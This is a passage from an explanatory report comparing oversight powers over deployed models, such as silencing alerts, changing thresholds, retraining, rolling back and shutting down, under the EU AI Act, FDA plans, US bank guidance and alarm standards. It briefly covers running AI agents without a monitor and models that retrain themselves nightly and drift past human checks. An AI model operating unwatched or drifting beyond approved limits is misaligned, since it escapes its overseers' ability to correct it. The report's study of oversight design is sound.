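Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure was disrupted. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A hurried repair can destroy evidence, as happened when OpenAI rebuilt its shared service and erased the agents' message board. Saving a copy of the faulty model before restoring an earlier version would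 reduce this risk.

Drift caught before it does harm isn't a serious incident, so it would normally come under the provider's monitoring instead. Whether outsiders hear about these near misses will depend largely on what providers choose to publish.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including electricity supply. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. There is therefore no record yet of how well companies comply.

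### Banks and the people who challenge their models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to flag payments that may involve money laundering. From 2011, American regulators' guidance on managing errors in these models was SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a notice from the FDIC, one of the three regulators, confirms that they rescinded the existing guidance.

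The new guidance calls for *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by people with expertise, independence and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". A bank should normally validate a model before using it. If it urgently needs the model sooner, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

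Once the model is in use, the bank compares its outputs with what happened. If the errors persistently exceed the bank's own limits, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild the model. It can also apply an *overlay*, which adjusts the output without changing the model. At the substation, an overlay would mean adding 3 megawatts to the forecast by hand until somebody corrected the records. An overlay is quick to apply and remove, but it needs an expiry date, because leaving it in place after the correction would make the forecast too high.

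The Federal Reserve also recommends an inventory of models, clear responsibilities, and documentation that helps staff track recommendations, responses and exceptions. A bank that buys a model may not have access to its code or data, but should still check its results.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory, so it apparently wouldn't cover a rule that flags every transfer above some round number, even if that number produced more alerts than the staff could handle. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover a language model that investigated and closed those alerts. The Federal Reserve expects banks to control such systems through their ordinary risk management. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about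 AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if a bank's poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. Without an enforceable standard, there is no official count of violations to show how many banks comply.

### The five powers compared

| | Industrial alarms (ISA-18.2) | Medical software with an FDA plan | High-risk AI in the EU | Large US banks |
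|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence or disregard an alert | Operator, for a preset time | Clinician, under hospital policy | Deployer's overseer | Bank decides |
| Change a threshold | Staff with access rights, after approval | Manufacturer, within the plan; hospital, if the device has adjustable settings | Provider; deployer within the instructions | Bank decides, subject to effective challenge |
| Retrain or edit the model | Same approval procedure, for changes to alarm logic | Manufacturer, within the plan; otherwise often after FDA review | Provider, with a new assessment if the change is substantial | Model developers, subject to effective challenge |
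| Restore an earlier version | Engineers, from the master database | Manufacturer, as the plan provides | Provider, as a corrective measure | Bank decides |
| Switch the system off | Maintenance staff, one alarm at a time | Hospital can stop using it; manufacturer can recall it; FDA can order a recall if the danger is serious | Overseer or deployer; authorities can order withdrawal | Bank decides |
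| Evidence for a change | Review before the change | Test results within the plan's limits | Assessment against the Act's requirements | Validation and comparison with outcomes |
| Record | Time, person, old and new values | Manufacturer's quality records | System logs and technical documentation | Model inventory and documentation |
| Who must be told | Operators, through training, alarm lists and shift handovers | Users, through labelling and any required notices | Provider and authorities about risks and serious incidents | People affected by the model's limitations |

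The rules cover changing the model in much more detail than restoring an earlier version. An organisation that has never practised a restoration may find during an emergency that the old model no longer runs with the current software or data.

An AI developer that turns off the monitor on a group of agents should usually stop the agents too, because there may be nobody watching them. By contrast, a hospital that turns off its sepsis alerts still has nurses watching the patients.

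### Frontline staff or a central team?

People who handle alerts every day often notice a problem first and know facts that the model lacks. The university security analysts who recognised their students' encrypted tunnels could have written a sensible exception that morning. But a central team can compare many sites, test a change on past data and notice that an exception at one site would hide attacks at another. Gaube and colleagues accordingly place retraining in the systemic layer of oversight, away from the people who handle individual outputs.

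Both local and central control over these settings can do harm. Target's security staff turned off a feature that could have deleted the intruders' malware. A central team that insisted on one alert threshold everywhere would have set the wrong threshold for some of the hospitals using Epic's sepsis model.

The better choice depends on how long central review takes and how much a mistaken change costs. Suppose a bad threshold costs $500 a day. Local staff can change it in one day but get the change wrong 20% of the time, while a central team takes 30 days and gets it wrong 5% of the time. If a mistake costs C, the expected costs are

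local: 500 + 0.20 × C

central: 15,000 + 0.05 × C

With these invented figures, the two are equal when C is about $97,000. The company should let local staff decide when C is lower and the central team decide when it is higher. If the central team could finish in seven days, the break-even point would fall to $20,000. Much of the case against central authority therefore depends on its being slow.

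The calculation also supports giving frontline staff any power whose effects are easy to undo. Shelving an alarm is one example, because it expires automatically and appears on a list colleagues can see. A threshold change could work the same way if it lapsed after a week unless the central team confirmed it. The engineer would get relief immediately, and the central team would have a week to decide whether to keep the change.

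### Responsibility without power

Frontline staff may have formal authority that they can't use in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes cases of this. In one, Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

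In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted for their students, and about 40% of students received lower grades than predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the model, how Ofqual applied it, or individual results. The Polish advisers couldn't change their model either, but they could in theory change individual results.

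The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a practical way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, real authority to overrule them, and intentions that suit the role. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, failed to meet the last condition. Staff could in theory override the notices, but managers set targets for the number issued, and many employees processed them without proper review.

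In an experiment that the EDPS describes, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals to make hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI. They were no more likely to follow a fair AI than an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving such reviewers more power over a model wouldn't necessarily improve it, because their employer would also have to want the errors corrected.

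The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often oversight fails, and it says its paper offers no legal interpretation. But the cases suggest how an inspector could check whether overseers have the "authority" that Article 26 of the AI Act requires. A job description won't settle this, so the inspector should ask how often staff have overruled the system or asked for a change to the model, how long they waited for an answer, and whether anyone suffered for asking.

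Override rates are as hard to interpret here as they are for drug warnings. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time, which could reflect good advice or automation bias. In a sample of cases, officers could record their own assessment before seeing the system's, which would help distinguish the two.

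People with formal responsibility can also be blamed after an accident. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the organisation allowed an unmanageable number of alerts. At Milford Haven, the operators who faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes could hardly have redesigned the alarm system during the emergency, but others could have done so long before the storm.

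### Scheduled or automatic updates

If a central team retrains a model every 90 days, the model will be out of date for an average of 45 days after a lasting change in the world. If its errors cost $500 a day, that delay costs $22,500. A model that updates itself every night could start adapting the next day, but it might also learn from a faulty meter, a temporary fault or an intruder before anyone looked at the data.

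FDA guidance allows updates to be automatic or manual, and to be the same for every device or different at each site. A change control plan should specify which. Separate updates can fit local patients better, but 100 hospitals could then have 100 different models, and a successful test at one hospital would be weak evidence that the models at the others work.

One compromise is to let software retrain a candidate model every night but keep the current one in place until a person approves the replacement. This works for a few models, but if a company has 50 and each approval takes half an hour, reviewing them all would take 25 hours of work a day, and reviewers would soon approve replacements without properly checking them.

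Another option is to approve small changes automatically and send only large ones to a person. The limit then has to apply to the total change as well as to each step. If software may raise the substation's 12-megawatt threshold by 1% a night, the threshold can reach 29 megawatts in 90 nights without a single large change. A rule requiring approval once the threshold was 10% away from the last value a person had approved would involve an engineer after about ten nights. She could then check whether the district had gained more heat pumps or the equipment was slowly failing.
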